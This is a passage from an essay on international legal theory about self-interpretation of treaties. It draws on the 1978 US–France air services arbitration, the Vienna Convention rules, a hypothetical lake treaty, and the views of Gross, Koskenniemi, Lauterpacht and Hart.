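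The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration, on the understanding that Pan Am could keep flying in the meantime. It began to retaliate before France answered. On 9 May the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American regulator, ordered Air France and another French airline, UTA, to file all their schedules for flights to and from the United States, the first step in a procedure for restricting foreign carriers. On 13 May France accepted arbitration in principle and protested against the order. On 31 May the Board issued a second order, due to take effect on 12 July, which would have barred Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles for as long as France barred Pan Am's service.

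On 11 July the governments signed a *compromis*, an agreement that sends a dispute to arbitration and sets out the questions. The first question, on which the answer would bind both states, was whether an American airline had the right to change gauge in London. The second, on which the answer would be advisory, was whether the United States had been entitled to act as it did against the French airlines. The Board had to withdraw its orders at once.

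The *compromis* also covered the months before the award. The parties wanted "strict equality of balance" between the American position that Pan Am should be allowed to change gauge during the arbitration and the French position that it should not. They agreed on 95 flights in each direction between 17 July and 10 December. Pan Am's plan of six a week would have produced 192 between 1 May and 10 December, so the negotiators appear to have allowed almost exactly half. The agreement gave practical effect to Gross's idea that the two readings have equal status, which usually remains abstract.

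### What the silence in the agreement meant

The three arbitrators were Willem Riphagen of the Netherlands, who presided, the American Thomas Ehrlich and the Frenchman Paul Reuter. They heard the parties in Geneva on 20 and 21 November and gave their award on 9 December, a day before the deadline.

Each government had drawn a sweeping conclusion from the agreement's silence about third countries. France argued that because a state controls the airspace over its territory, a treaty granting traffic rights must be read strictly and forbids any change of gauge it does not expressly permit. The United States argued that the parties had restricted such changes only in their own territory and had left airlines free to make them elsewhere. The American argument partly resembles the *Lotus* principle, although the United States derived the freedom from the agreement rather than from sovereignty.

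The tribunal rejected both positions as too extreme. Some changes of gauge in third countries must be lawful, because an aircraft can break down when no replacement of the same size is available, and an airline flying round the world has to change planes somewhere. The agreement did not mention aircraft types or crew numbers, and the governments had not amended it when jets arrived, which suggested that they had left most operational matters to the airlines. But an unlimited freedom to change gauge would let an airline get round the agreement's rules on routes and capacity.

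To find the line between the two, the arbitrators read the treaty as a whole. It dealt with services along a whole route, and from this they took the idea of continuous service. An airline may change to a smaller plane on the way to Paris if the passengers are still on what is really a single service, but it may not use the change to run two separate services under one permission. The arbitrators compared this tentative answer with the Chicago Convention of 1944, a similar Anglo-American agreement concluded a few months before the French one, and the parties' practice, and found nothing inconsistent with it. They held, by two votes to one, that Pan Am could change gauge in London as long as the service was continuous.

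Reuter dissented because he thought the negotiators of 1946 had seen the problem, failed to agree and knowingly left the gap. In his view, an arbitrator who filled it would be making law that the states had chosen not to make. Until the states reached a further agreement, the general rules on airspace applied, and Pan Am needed French permission. But he thought France could not refuse at will, since it had a serious duty to negotiate.

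The disagreement matters for any treaty that is silent on an important issue. A government interpreting such a treaty alone can present a deliberate gap as an implied permission or an implied ban, and here two governments with capable lawyers did so. The majority adopted a test that neither had proposed, which is evidence that the correct reading, or at least the one an arbitrator will give, may lie between the readings the parties treat as the only options.

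### Retaliation before and during arbitration

On the second question, the arbitrators held unanimously that the United States had been entitled to take its action against the French airlines. They reasoned that, unless special treaty obligations provide otherwise, "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". A state that considers itself the victim of a breach may respond with countermeasures, short of unlawful force. Countermeasures are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to the other state's breach.

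France had argued that a state may retaliate only when it has no other way of settling the dispute, and the agreement provided for arbitration. The United States replied that a state already benefiting from its own reading has little reason to hurry to a tribunal. Until a tribunal is in place that can quickly order temporary measures, the injured state needs some means of pressure.

The arbitrators largely accepted the American argument and tied the right to retaliate to the stage the dispute had reached. A duty to negotiate does not remove the right. Countermeasures can restore the balance between the parties and encourage them to keep talking, though the arbitrators warned that retaliation may provoke more retaliation. They wrote that a state that retaliates should be betting on its opponent's good sense rather than its weakness. A promise to arbitrate does not remove the right either,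 as long as no tribunal can yet act. The arbitrators regretted this, but thought states might be more willing to accept arbitration if they kept a remedy until it began. A state that retaliates before then must do everything it can to speed up the case, which they thought the United States had done.

Once a tribunal can act and has power to order interim measures, which protect the parties' rights until judgment, the parties lose the right to start countermeasures to the extent that the tribunal can achieve the same ends. The tribunal may also order them to drop countermeasures already in force. If its interim powers are narrow, the parties may still have some room for countermeasures.

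The arbitrators also required some equivalence between the countermeasure and the alleged breach. France complained that Air France stood to lose undisputed rights worth far more than the disputed right Pan Am was claiming. The United States considered the two services roughly equal. The arbitrators thought comparing the airlines' losses was not enough, because the French refusal raised a question of principle that mattered for the many other air agreements the United States had signed. In that light, the American measures did not seem "clearly disproportionate". The arbitrators admitted that neither side had supplied enough evidence and that their own assessment was very approximate. Reuter voted with the others but said that one could still have serious doubts.

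This way of measuring proportion favours states with wide interests. The United States had a worldwide network of air agreements, so it could argue that a dispute about six flights a week affected its whole aviation policy. A small state with two agreements could not have argued this about an identical refusal. According to the casebook notes that accompany *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), many members from developing countries later raised a similar worry in the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the codified law of countermeasures. They feared that powerful states would use the right to take countermeasures to put economic and political pressure on weaker states that could not realistically respond in kind.

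### What happens if the retaliating state is wrong

The arbitrators did not clearly say whether the American countermeasures would have been unlawful if they had decided that France was right about London. The phrase "at its own risk" depends on the answer to that question.

Some of their language suggests that they would not. They wrote that the lawfulness of the American action had to be considered regardless of whether France had violated the agreement, and they described the right to respond as arising when "in one State's view" another has committed a breach. Read literally, this comes close to making a sincere belief enough to justify retaliation. France would then have had to put up with lawful retaliation even if it had been entitled to act as it did. That is hard to reconcile with Gross's view that one state's reading cannot alter another's rights.

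But the next sentence of the award supports the opposite reading. In it, the arbitrators said they would ask whether the United States had broken its obligations even assuming that France had broken the agreement first. On that reading, they set aside the question of France's breach to examine the limits on retaliation, such as proportionality and the duty to negotiate. They took no position on mistaken retaliation because they had just decided the London question in favour of the United States and did not need to. This reading is better because it explains why they could separate the two questions and fits the later codified law, under which a countermeasure needs an actual breach. The passage also comes from the advisory half of the award, so the sentence most quoted in favour of self-interpretation did not bind even France and the United States.

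The outcome shows how small the risk can be in practice when a state loses. France had sent a plane back based on a reading that the tribunal rejected, and Pan Am lost about eleven weeks of flights before the interim arrangement began. France paid nothing under the award. The governments had asked the tribunal only what the agreement permitted, and the arbitrators noted that nobody had asked them to find a breach or set compensation. The United States withdrew its orders before Air France lost any flights to Los Angeles.

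Retaliation may have helped to secure binding arbitration. The original agreement provided only for an advisory report, and France told the tribunal that the United States had kept its orders in place to make France accept a binding decision. The United States denied any undue pressure and said that France, too, had thought binding arbitration the best course. The parties signed the day before Air France would have lost its route, which fits the French account at least as well as the American one. Less than nine months passed between the refusal and the award. Each state had something the other wanted, and neither had to give up anything vital while it waited.

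### Acting at one's own risk when no ruling comes

The view is clearest when a court eventually rules, because the ruling establishes which states were wrong, and those states owe something. Without a ruling, it is hard to say what the risk is.

A government that misreads a treaty still risks the other party's reaction. Southland may close its ports to Northland's ferries, refuse to sign the next agreement, or adopt Northland's convenient definition of danger when its own turn comes to save water. But Southland reacts to what it believes about the lake, so if its gauge is faulty, Northland faces the same closed ports even though it obeyed the treaty. The risk a state takes therefore depends on its neighbour's opinion rather than on who is right, which is much less than the doctrine seems to promise.

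How much a state risks also depends on its strength, as Gross was well aware. In an ironic 1965 essay, *Problems of International Adjudication and Compliance with International Law*, he mocked American lawyers' arguments for the naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962. The UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and one of the lawyers had pointed out that this does not read "if, and only if". Gross suggested reading the rest of the Charter the same way, so that states must settle disputes "not only" by peaceful means. He then proposed a general canon under which every rule means what it says, what it does not say and the opposite, and no rule prevents a state from taking the measures that "in its judgment" its survival requires. He called the last part the auto-interpretation principle.

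Gross added that every state would act "at its peril" under this canon, so a state without much power had better be careful with it, "lest they be accused of flouting international law" and punished as well. He was mocking governments that treat their own reading as a licence, which he had always rejected. But the joke also exposes a weakness in his 1953 position, because two readings may have equal status in law while only one of the two states is powerful enough to risk acting on its reading.

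A ruling does not remove the problem entirely, either. In the same essay Gross opposed a proposal by the American lawyer Roger Fisher to let states veto International Court judgments against them. He thought it would destroy the binding force on which all adjudication rests. He also thought the United States did not need it, because enforcing the Court's judgments falls to the Security Council, where a permanent member can block any action against itself and so faces limited risk even if it loses a case.

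A defender of the mainstream view can answer that a state keeps a right even when it cannot enforce it. The difference between auto-interpretation and auto-decision still matters to governments. If Northland's reading were final, Southland would be the wrongdoer as soon as it retaliated, and other states would have to treat it as one. On Gross's view, those states can look at the treaty and the gauges and judge for themselves. Southland's claim also keeps some value in later bargaining. Negotiators settled on 95 flights for Pan Am, treating an unproven American claim as worth about half its full value.

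That answer is sound, but it assumes that the dispute stays open in fact as well as in law. France controlled the runway at Orly and the United States controlled the one at Los Angeles, so each could withhold something until the arbitrators met, and an airline can resume a suspended route. At the lake, Northland controls the pumps, and unless Southland has something comparable to withhold, Northland can keep pumping on its own reading for as long as the dispute lasts. If the fish die in the meantime, a duty to stop pumping can no longer save them, even though Southland's reading still has equal status.

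## The view that interpretation is a shared practice with common rules

Gross gave the two readings of the lake treaty equal legal status because neither government can bind the other, but one reading may still be better than the other. Suppose Northland announced that "the lake" meant an ornamental pond behind its parliament. Southland's lawyers would treat this as a refusal to perform the treaty rather than a rival interpretation, and most lawyers in Northland would privately agree.

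Some international lawyers build on that reaction to argue that no state really interprets alone, because a reading counts only if others trained in the same practice can recognise it as one. Northland may choose its reading without asking anybody, but it does not set the standard for a defensible one. According to Opinio Juris' *The Rise of Interpretive Communities in Treaty Interpretation* (2015), states still do most interpretation themselves, which makes government legal advisers extremely influential even though they cannot issue binding decisions.

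### One clause under Articles 31 to 33

The common rules are in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention. The phrase "dangerously low" in the lake treaty can show how they work. Northland says the duty to stop pumping begins only when taps in the lakeside towns run dry. Southland thinks it begins when the fish are at risk. The ferry company wants it to begin when boats can no longer dock, and the hotels want it to begin when the beaches turn to mud.

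Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty's words in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The ordinary meaning of "dangerously" rules out the hotels' reading, since a muddy beach is unpleasant but not dangerous. It also counts against Northland, because a danger exists before harm occurs. Northland therefore moves to a better position, that the duty begins when the drinking water is at risk.

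Context includes the preamble, any annexes, and agreements the parties made in connection with the treaty. If an annex lists the depths of the towns' intake pipes and of the main spawning beds, but nothing about harbours, the ferry company's reading loses most of its support. Purpose matters too. If the treaty's stated purpose in the preamble is to preserve the lake for the towns and fisheries that depend on it, counting only drinking water would leave the fisheries unprotected, although Northland can reply that a lake with enough water for the towns will usually have enough for the fish.

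Article 31 also requires the interpreter to take account of what the parties did later. Suppose that in three dry summers both governments stopped their pumps at 3.9 metres, the level at which the spawning beds begin to dry out, and each wrote to the other that the treaty required this. Their practice supports Southland and is evidence that the treaty's vague word means 3.9 metres. The interpreter must also take account of other rules that bind both states, such as a fisheries convention they have both joined, and must give a term a special meaning if the parties intended one.

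Article 32 lets the interpreter consider the records of the negotiations and the circumstances in which the parties made the treaty. These can confirm a reading, or settle the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Northland would struggle to defend its reading if the minutes showed that it had proposed "dangerously low for human use" and that Southland had insisted on deleting the last three words.

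Article 33 deals with treaties written in more than one language. Each official text has equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise, and the interpreter presumes that the texts mean the same thing. If the other rules don't resolve a difference between the texts, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. If the Southland text has a word that means "harmful to living things", the reading that fits both texts covers people and fish but not ferries.

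Northland's reading is still possible, but its lawyers now have to explain why the annex, the three summers and the deleted phrase do not defeat it. The articles do not resolve the conflict between the gauges, so two governments that accept 3.9 metres as the limit may still disagree about whether the lake has reached it.

### When conduct or silence becomes agreement

Later practice is powerful evidence, so it matters what qualifies. The International Law Commission adopted conclusions on this in 2018, which the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) reproduces. The Commission requires a common understanding of the treaty's meaning that the parties are aware of and accept, though this understanding need not be a legally binding agreement.

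Parallel conduct is therefore not enough. If power cuts stopped Northland's pumps in those three summers, Northland was not applying the treaty. Governments also take no position on a treaty's meaning when they merely agree on a temporary practical arrangement. Under this test, the 95 flights that France and the United States allowed Pan Am in 1978 would not be evidence of what their air agreement meant. The weight of an agreed practice depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeat it. One party's own practice counts only as a supplementary aid under Article 32, so Northland cannot create an agreed meaning simply by pumping for years.

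But it may be able to if Southland keeps quiet. Under the Commission's conclusions, a party's silence may amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction", which lawyers call acquiescence. If Northland formally notifies Southland that the treaty lets it pump down to 3.5 metres, and then does so for ten years without protest from Southland, Southland will struggle to argue later that the limit was 3.9. If Northland made the claim only in a domestic water bulletin, Southland could more plausibly say that it had no reason to respond.

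The best-known example concerns Preah Vihear, a temple on the border between Thailand and Cambodia. A 1904 treaty set the border there along a watershed. French officers then drew a map that placed the temple in Cambodia, which was under French rule. Siam, as Thailand was then called, received the map in 1908 and did not object for decades. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Siam had accepted the line on the map, and it saw no need to establish where the watershed ran.

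A government that disagrees with its neighbour's reading therefore has good reason to say so promptly and in writing, even if no court is likely to hear the dispute. The Commission did limit what practice can achieve. It presumes that parties who act on a treaty mean to interpret it, and it notes that states have not generally recognised a power to amend treaties by practice alone.

### The people who recognise a good reading

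Johnstone (1991) argues in *Treaty Interpretation* that these rules get their force from the people who use them. He borrows the idea of an "interpretive community" from the literary critic Stanley Fish, who argued that readers agree about a text because they share habits of reading, not because its meaning is fixed in advance. Johnstone finds two such communities around a treaty, a narrow one of the officials who negotiate and run it and a broad one of experts and officials engaged in treaty practice generally. The government legal adviser has a key role in both. Johnstone tests the theory on the American dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because governments are unlikely to submit such a political agreement to an impartial tribunal.

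The international lawyer Fuad Zarbiyev, in *The ‘cash value’ of the rules of treaty interpretation* (2018), thinks the rules cannot lead anyone straight to a meaning. They work like the rules of evidence in a trial, which determine what the parties may put before the court but not who wins. Literary critics use Flaubert's letters to his mistress to interpret *Madame Bovary*, but a lawyer who based a reading of a treaty on a negotiator's private letters would fail to persuade. In the 1960s the Greek government wanted interpreters to look for the parties' intention "by every possible means in every possible way", but the Vienna Convention adopted a narrower approach. Zarbiyev sees a practical benefit in this, since negotiators who know what materials later readers will use can draft accordingly.

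*The Province of the Rules of Treaty Interpretation*, the first chapter of Zarbiyev and Andrea Bianchi's book *Demystifying Treaty Interpretation*, takes the argument further with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. After 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004 and 1,008. He may have understood the instruction to mean adding two up to 1,000 and four after that, and repeating the instruction will not prove him wrong. He is wrong because people who can count don't use the word "add" that way. Similarly, the Vienna rules cannot ensure that they are used correctly, but lawyers share enough unwritten conventions about how to use them to reject some interpretations.

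### How the need for reasons produces compliance

A shared standard for good readings matters only if governments care about meeting it. In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) argue that governments usually do, but admit that nobody can prove it. People often repeat the American lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, but the Chayeses know of no one who has supplied the evidence. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption is that states generally tend to comply, and they explain why this is plausible.

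Part of the explanation is bureaucratic, since following a rule takes an administration less work than recalculating its interests every week. Officials who dislike a treaty argue about what its words require. They seldom propose breaking it outright, and anyone who does has a heavy burden of persuasion.

A state that faces a complaint argues that the treaty's wording is ambiguous, that it lacks the means to comply, or that the changes the treaty demands take time. If the other parties accept this defence, there is strictly speaking no violation. If they don't, they answer it, and the Chayeses think this exchange, which is often public, helps to clarify the rule when no arbiter can. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during construction work, although it had promised the Soviet Union not to conceal such things deliberately. The two governments ended the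 argument by expressly banning such shelters in their next arms treaty, signed in 1979.

### Koskenniemi on good arguments for both sides

Critics accept that governments argue in this way but deny that the rules decide anything. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, the Greek delegation already warned of a vicious circle, because rules of interpretation need interpreting too. The British lawyer Philip Allott called Article 31 "a bolting-together of conflicting ideas". Ordinary meaning often doesn't help when a term is disputed. In 2006, an arbitral tribunal could define "fair and equitable treatment" only in words almost as vague.

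The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi made the fullest version of the criticism in *From Apology to Utopia* (1989). He argued that a legal claim against a state has to meet two conflicting demands. It must rest on what states have really willed and done, or it is only somebody's morality. It must also bind the state whatever the state now wants, or it just excuses power. An opponent can always attack a claim for failing one of these demands, and the claimant can repair it only by exposing it to attack under the other.

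In the lake dispute, Northland may argue that it never consented to protect fish. Southland replies that the text both governments signed is what counts. Northland asks why the text should matter except as evidence of what they agreed, and Southland asks how anyone could know what they agreed except from the text. Neither has made a mistake, and they could swap arguments next year in a dispute about ferries. An outsider who claims to know what the two governments jointly intended must also claim to know it better than they do.

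Koskenniemi thinks the shared grammar works very well, and that it produces competent arguments for opposite results. A 2006 study for the International Law Commission, which he finalised, says it is "hard to think of any approach to interpretation" that Articles 31 and 32 would exclude. He attributes any predictability in decisions to what he calls structural bias, an institution's settled preference for some of the outcomes that the rules allow.

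A 1975 case fits his account well. A British prisoner named Golder wanted to consult a solicitor about suing a prison officer for libel, and the Home Secretary refused. The European Convention on Human Rights guaranteed a fair trial but did not mention a right to bring a case. By nine votes to three, the European Court of Human Rights relied on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention to hold that the text implied this right. In his separate opinion, Judge Fitzmaurice concluded that governments would not have accepted such a duty without stating it, and attributed the disagreement to a difference in "attitude or frame of mind". The European Commission of Human Rights, which had considered the case first, had also acknowledged that "what one 'finds' in a text often depends on what one is looking for."

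Hernández, in *Interpretative Authority and the International Judiciary*, replies that indeterminacy has limits, since nobody can defend a reading that clearly contradicts the text. That is right, but governments rarely fight over readings that bad. In most of their disputes, each side has a competent lawyer and a respectable argument, and Koskenniemi's criticism is much harder to answer in those cases.

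### Who can afford to object

If the rules allow opposed readings, something else must determine which one prevails, most likely power. The doctrine of acquiescence adds to the advantage of powerful states, because a state that must protest to preserve its reading needs people who notice the rival claim, understand it and have time to reply.

Zarbiyev (2023), in *A Quiet Revolution in the Making?*, reports that only a small minority of governments respond to the International Law Commission's drafts, even when the Commission invites comments. Some do not know the details of its work, and others have too few staff or too little expertise. Some keep quiet on purpose. One government's legal adviser, asked which of two methods for drawing sea boundaries his country favoured, replied that it depended on the part of the coast. Yet in 2012 the International Court of Justice treated the lack of reaction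 to the Commission's work as evidence of what states believed the law to be, so a government with too few lawyers to read a draft rule may still help to confirm it by not responding.

Powerful states also produce more of the conduct that others later cite as practice, because they have more ships, aircraft and satellites. More detailed treaties do not obviously help weaker states. Chayes and Chayes contrast the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, which was two or three pages long, with a later arms treaty the size of a telephone book. They warn that only a small circle of experts may be able to understand, or manipulate, very complex rules.

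The Commission's wording gives weaker states a partial answer, because they can argue that the circumstances did not call for them to react, particularly if the claim concerned a distant dispute. Small states can also pool their lawyers, as island states did in the climate negotiations. A short letter of protest preserves a claim at little expense, but a government that relies on its neighbour for loans or military protection may not dare to send one.

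### States, courts and treaty bodies

States also compete with courts and other interpreters over what treaties mean. Zarbiyev points out that no treaty specifies how much weight each interpreter deserves. He argues that a reading gains authority when others find it attractive, for instance because it seems obvious or comes from someone impartial. For a long time the treaty parties' joint reading had no serious rival, since there were few courts and treaties mostly concerned the governments that signed them. Courts now have influence well beyond their formal powers. A judgment binds only the parties to the case, but Hernández observes that other states and lawyers tend to follow its reasoning.

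Expert committees have had less success. In 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears individual complaints under a treaty on civil and political rights, drafted a statement that its views on those complaints were legally binding. The United States called this an "extraordinary assertion of authority", other governments objected too, and the Committee dropped it. Under the UN General Assembly text, nobody may presume that a party's silence about an expert body's reading of a treaty is acceptance.

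The most surprising change concerns authentic interpretation, which is a reading of a treaty that all its parties agree on. The traditional view, which Berner shares, is that such a reading binds everyone who applies the treaty. In its 2018 commentary, the International Law Commission said that these agreements are not necessarily binding. Zarbiyev finds its reasoning exceedingly formalistic and notes that the Commission had said the opposite only a few years earlier. Very few governments engaged with the change, and only Greece and Poland objected.

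Arbitrators have already used the Commission's argument in cases that investors bring against states. They have reason to favor it, because a state being sued could help to rewrite the rule during the case. In 2001, Canada, Mexico and the United States issued a joint interpretation of their trade agreement's investment chapter while investors had cases pending under it. The change matters much less between two states with no court, because nobody can overrule what they agree.

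### Telling a constraint from an excuse

A government that cites Article 31 may have followed it, or may have decided first and asked its lawyers for a justification afterwards, and its speech will sound the same either way. Better evidence that the rules constrain governments would be a record, made before the decision, showing that officials wanted an option and could have taken it, but dropped it because no defensible reading allowed it. It would also help if a government accepted a reading against itself that it had earlier used against a rival.

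The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 comes close to the first kind of evidence. According to Chayes and Chayes, State Department lawyers advised that Soviet missiles in Cuba were not an "armed attack", so the United States could not lawfully use force without approval from the Organization of American States. President Kennedy chose a naval quarantine over an air strike and obtained the organization's approval. The Chayeses say only that the legal argument contributed to the choice. Abram Chayes was the department's legal adviser at the time, so he was well placed to know but not a neutral witness. Kennedy also had strong military reasons to avoid an air strike, and many lawyers thought the quarantine itself was unlawful.

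A trade dispute from the Nixon years is better evidence for the sceptics. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, but American steelmakers wanted less competition from Japan. The administration's lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese producers promised to limit their own sales. The rule changed the form of the steelmakers' protection but did not prevent it.

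In the 1980s the Pentagon set up a legal unit to keep its missile-defence programme within the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by checking each planned test against detailed internal rules. The Chayeses believe that the unit applied these rules conscientiously, and this was a real check before each test took place. But the rules were secret, and the Chayeses doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests whose limits it could not observe from outside. The unit may have interpreted the treaty soundly, but only lawyers working for the US government could judge whether it had.

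## The view that law needs an impartial judge

Hersch Lauterpacht thought that even the most scrupulous government lawyers could not replace an impartial judge. He had studied under Kelsen in Vienna, moved to Britain in 1923 and later became a judge of the International Court of Justice. His book *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933) applies to states the old maxim of domestic law that nobody may be the judge in their own cause. It came out in the year Hitler took power, when the League of Nations had just failed to undo Japan's seizure of Manchuria.

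### The argument in steps

Lauterpacht's argument runs over several hundred pages, but it has roughly this form:

1. Legal rules are general and cases are particular, so someone has to decide how a rule applies.
2. If the state that owes a duty makes that decision with final effect, the duty extends only as far as the state chooses.
3. A duty that extends only as far as its bearer chooses is not a legal duty.
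4. No class of dispute between states is by nature unfit for a judge.

He concluded that international law can fully bind states only if an impartial judge can decide any dispute about it, whether or not the accused state agrees at the time.

Scobbie's *The Theorist as Judge* traces the claim that rules need someone to apply them largely to Kelsen's view that law becomes more concrete in stages, from the constitution down to the judgment in a single case. Lauterpacht described judicial decisions as the last stage, because "every case is individual and every rule abstract".

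Many arbitration treaties of Lauterpacht's day excluded disputes that touched a state's "vital interests" or honour, and governments claimed the right to decide which disputes those were. Such a treaty resembles a borrower's promise to repay whatever he later decides he owes, which commits him to nothing. Lauterpacht replied that an obligation on these terms "does not constitute a legal bond", and he took the same position again as a judge in 1957.

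Gross's distinction between interpreting and deciding exposes a gap in this argument because, unlike the borrower's view of his debt, Northland's view of the lake is not final. Lauterpacht answered that the law becomes certain "only through final ascertainment by agencies other than the parties to the dispute". That is a weaker objection, since a duty can exist even when it is uncertain. His argument succeeds against auto-decision and against a self-judging clause that no court may review. For the ordinary lake treaty, it shows only that Northland's obligation is insecure.

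### Whether some disputes are too political for a court

Lawyers call a dispute justiciable if a court can properly decide it. When Lauterpacht wrote, most lawyers accepted that some disputes were "legal" and others "political", and that only the legal ones were justiciable. He thought international lawyers had invented the distinction to make the claim that states are above the law look respectable.

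One version of the distinction held that a court can't decide a case if no rule covers it. Lauterpacht answered that judges had always filled such gaps with analogies and general principles, and that they can always dismiss a claim that has no legal basis. He believed that no international tribunal had ever declared a *non liquet*, a finding that the law is too unclear to give an answer. But in 1996 the International Court of Justice said that it could not conclude definitively whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

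Another version held that judges cannot settle important disputes. Lauterpacht countered with the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, in which Britain accepted an award of 15.5 million dollars to the United States for damage done by Confederate warships built in British yards. He also argued that courts adequately protect vital interests, since most such interests are legal rights. For example, a state that fears foreign interference with its immigration policy has little to fear from a judge, who would normally dismiss another state's complaint about it.

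Others worried that judges would enforce outdated treaties, a pressing concern when Germany wanted to revise the Versailles settlement. Lauterpacht thought courts could soften old rules by interpreting them in light of their purpose. According to Scobbie, Lauterpacht would also have let a court make a non-binding recommendation that the winner give up some of what it had won. Lauterpacht regarded a demand for something to which a state had no right, such as a neighbour's province, as simply a claim that a court would reject. He concluded that what makes a dispute political is "the refusal of the State to submit the dispute to judicial settlement".

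Hans Morgenthau, later the best-known realist scholar of international relations, denied that every dispute is fit for a judge. His 1929 doctoral dissertation distinguished disputes, which concern a definite issue, from what he called tensions, which are broad struggles over power. A small dispute can come to symbolize a tension. Suppose Northland and Southland have competed for decades to dominate the region, and the lake has come to stand for that contest. A ruling that the limit is 3.7 metres would answer the question put to the court but leave the wider quarrel unchanged. The loser might defy the ruling, which would weaken the court.

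Lauterpacht, who reviewed the dissertation favourably, agreed that no rule can sort the two kinds of conflict in advance, because the difference depends on how strongly a government feels. He concluded that the distinction should be ignored, since otherwise a state could escape any court by announcing that it felt strongly. The two men were partly answering different questions. Lauterpacht showed that a judge can give a legal answer to any dispute, while Morgenthau doubted that the answer would always do any good, and Lauterpacht's reasoning does not prove that it would. Morgenthau's doubt did not amount to contempt for law, and E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law* rejects the common caricature in which he and his fellow realist Carr dismissed it out of hand.

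A case from 1931 partly supports both of them. Germany and Austria planned a customs union, which France and others saw as a step towards annexation. In an advisory opinion, the Permanent Court of International Justice found by eight votes to seven that the plan would break a promise Austria had made in 1922 to protect its economic independence. The judges thus answered a highly political question in legal terms. But Austria and Germany had dropped the plan two days earlier under financial and diplomatic pressure, and many observers thought the judges had divided along political lines.

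### Hart on law without courts

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart denied that legal duties depend on a judge. In the last chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he conceded that international law has no legislature, no courts with compulsory jurisdiction and no central system of sanctions, but he still counted it as law.

Hart's reasons come from his general theory, which Payandeh (2010) sets out in detail in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*. In that theory, primary rules tell people what to do, and secondary rules set out how to identify primary rules, change them and decide whether someone has broken them. Hart imagined a small community with only primary rules. Its members would have real obligations, because they accept the rules as standards and put pressure on anyone who breaks them. But they could not settle doubts about what the rules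 are or change the rules deliberately, and they would argue endlessly about whether someone had broken one.

Hart thought international law resembled this community in form. Its rules bind, but they are "not a system but a set of rules". He therefore accepted much of Lauterpacht's account of what international law lacks, but denied that the lack of a court makes its duties unreal. EJIL: Talk!'s *International Law* notes that he still conceded something to the sceptic, because he did not think the last doubts about the legal quality of international law could yet be removed.

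Payandeh objects that Hart compared international law mainly with private and criminal law, when constitutional law would have been a closer match because it also governs powerful public bodies. He would ask whether international institutions perform the functions of legislatures and courts, whatever form they take. The comparison with constitutional law is useful here because domestic courts also leave some constitutional questions undecided. American judges often decline to rule on foreign policy under the political question doctrine, yet few people conclude that the constitution contains no binding rules on the subject.

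Hart's view is more convincing than Lauterpacht's where a rule is clear. Both governments know without asking a judge that Northland may not pump the lake dry. Hart's account is less convincing when terms are vague. For Hart, a rule exists because people accept it as a common standard. If Northland accepts a duty to protect drinking water and Southland accepts a duty to protect fish, they have accepted the same wording but do not obviously share a rule for water levels between those two standards. Lauterpacht's demand for a judge is hardest to dismiss in such cases.

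### Judges behind the Vienna Convention

The governments that drafted the Vienna Convention faced a version of Lauterpacht's problem. The Convention lists grounds on which a state may be released from a treaty, including fraud, coercion, a material breach by another party and a fundamental change of circumstances. If each state could decide for itself whether one of these grounds applied, it could leave almost any treaty at will.

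Article 65 deals with this by requiring a state that wants to rely on one of the grounds to tell the other parties what it proposes to do and why. The state must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. It may go ahead if no party objects; otherwise, the parties must look for a peaceful solution.

Article 66 applies if the states have found no solution after twelve months. The conference adopted it in its closing days as part of a compromise put forward by ten states, most of them African. The article lets either side take a dispute about peremptory norms, such as the ban on torture, to the International Court of Justice. In any other dispute, including one about material breach, either side can only start conciliation. The conciliators have twelve months to report, and their report is not binding.

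Suppose Southland wants to suspend the lake treaty because it believes Northland has committed a material breach. The procedure could take more than two years, including the waiting periods and the time needed to appoint conciliators, and end with only a recommendation. If Northland rejected it, each government would again rely on its own reading of the treaty. And if Southland wants to keep the treaty and have Northland obey it, Article 66 doesn't apply, because a disagreement about what "dangerously low" means is not a claim that the treaty is invalid or has ended.

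Most of the great powers have stayed outside even this modest arrangement. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, and France never joined. Russia and China are parties but entered reservations to Article 66, which leaves the United Kingdom as the only permanent member of the Security Council bound by it. In 2006 the International Court of Justice rejected the Democratic Republic of the Congo's attempt to use the article against Rwanda, partly because Article 66 is not customary law and the Convention does not apply to treaties concluded before it took effect.

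### The trade court that ran out of judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) came much closer to what Lauterpacht wanted. Since 1995 a member has been able to bring a complaint without the other side's consent. The accused member can block the first request for a panel of adjudicators but not the second. Until 2019 the loser could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven members heard each case. The membership then adopted the ruling unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. If the loser did not comply, the winner could ask for permission to retaliate to an equivalent value. In 1978 the United States had acted against French airlines based on its own reading of an air agreement, whereas under the WTO rules it would have needed a ruling first.

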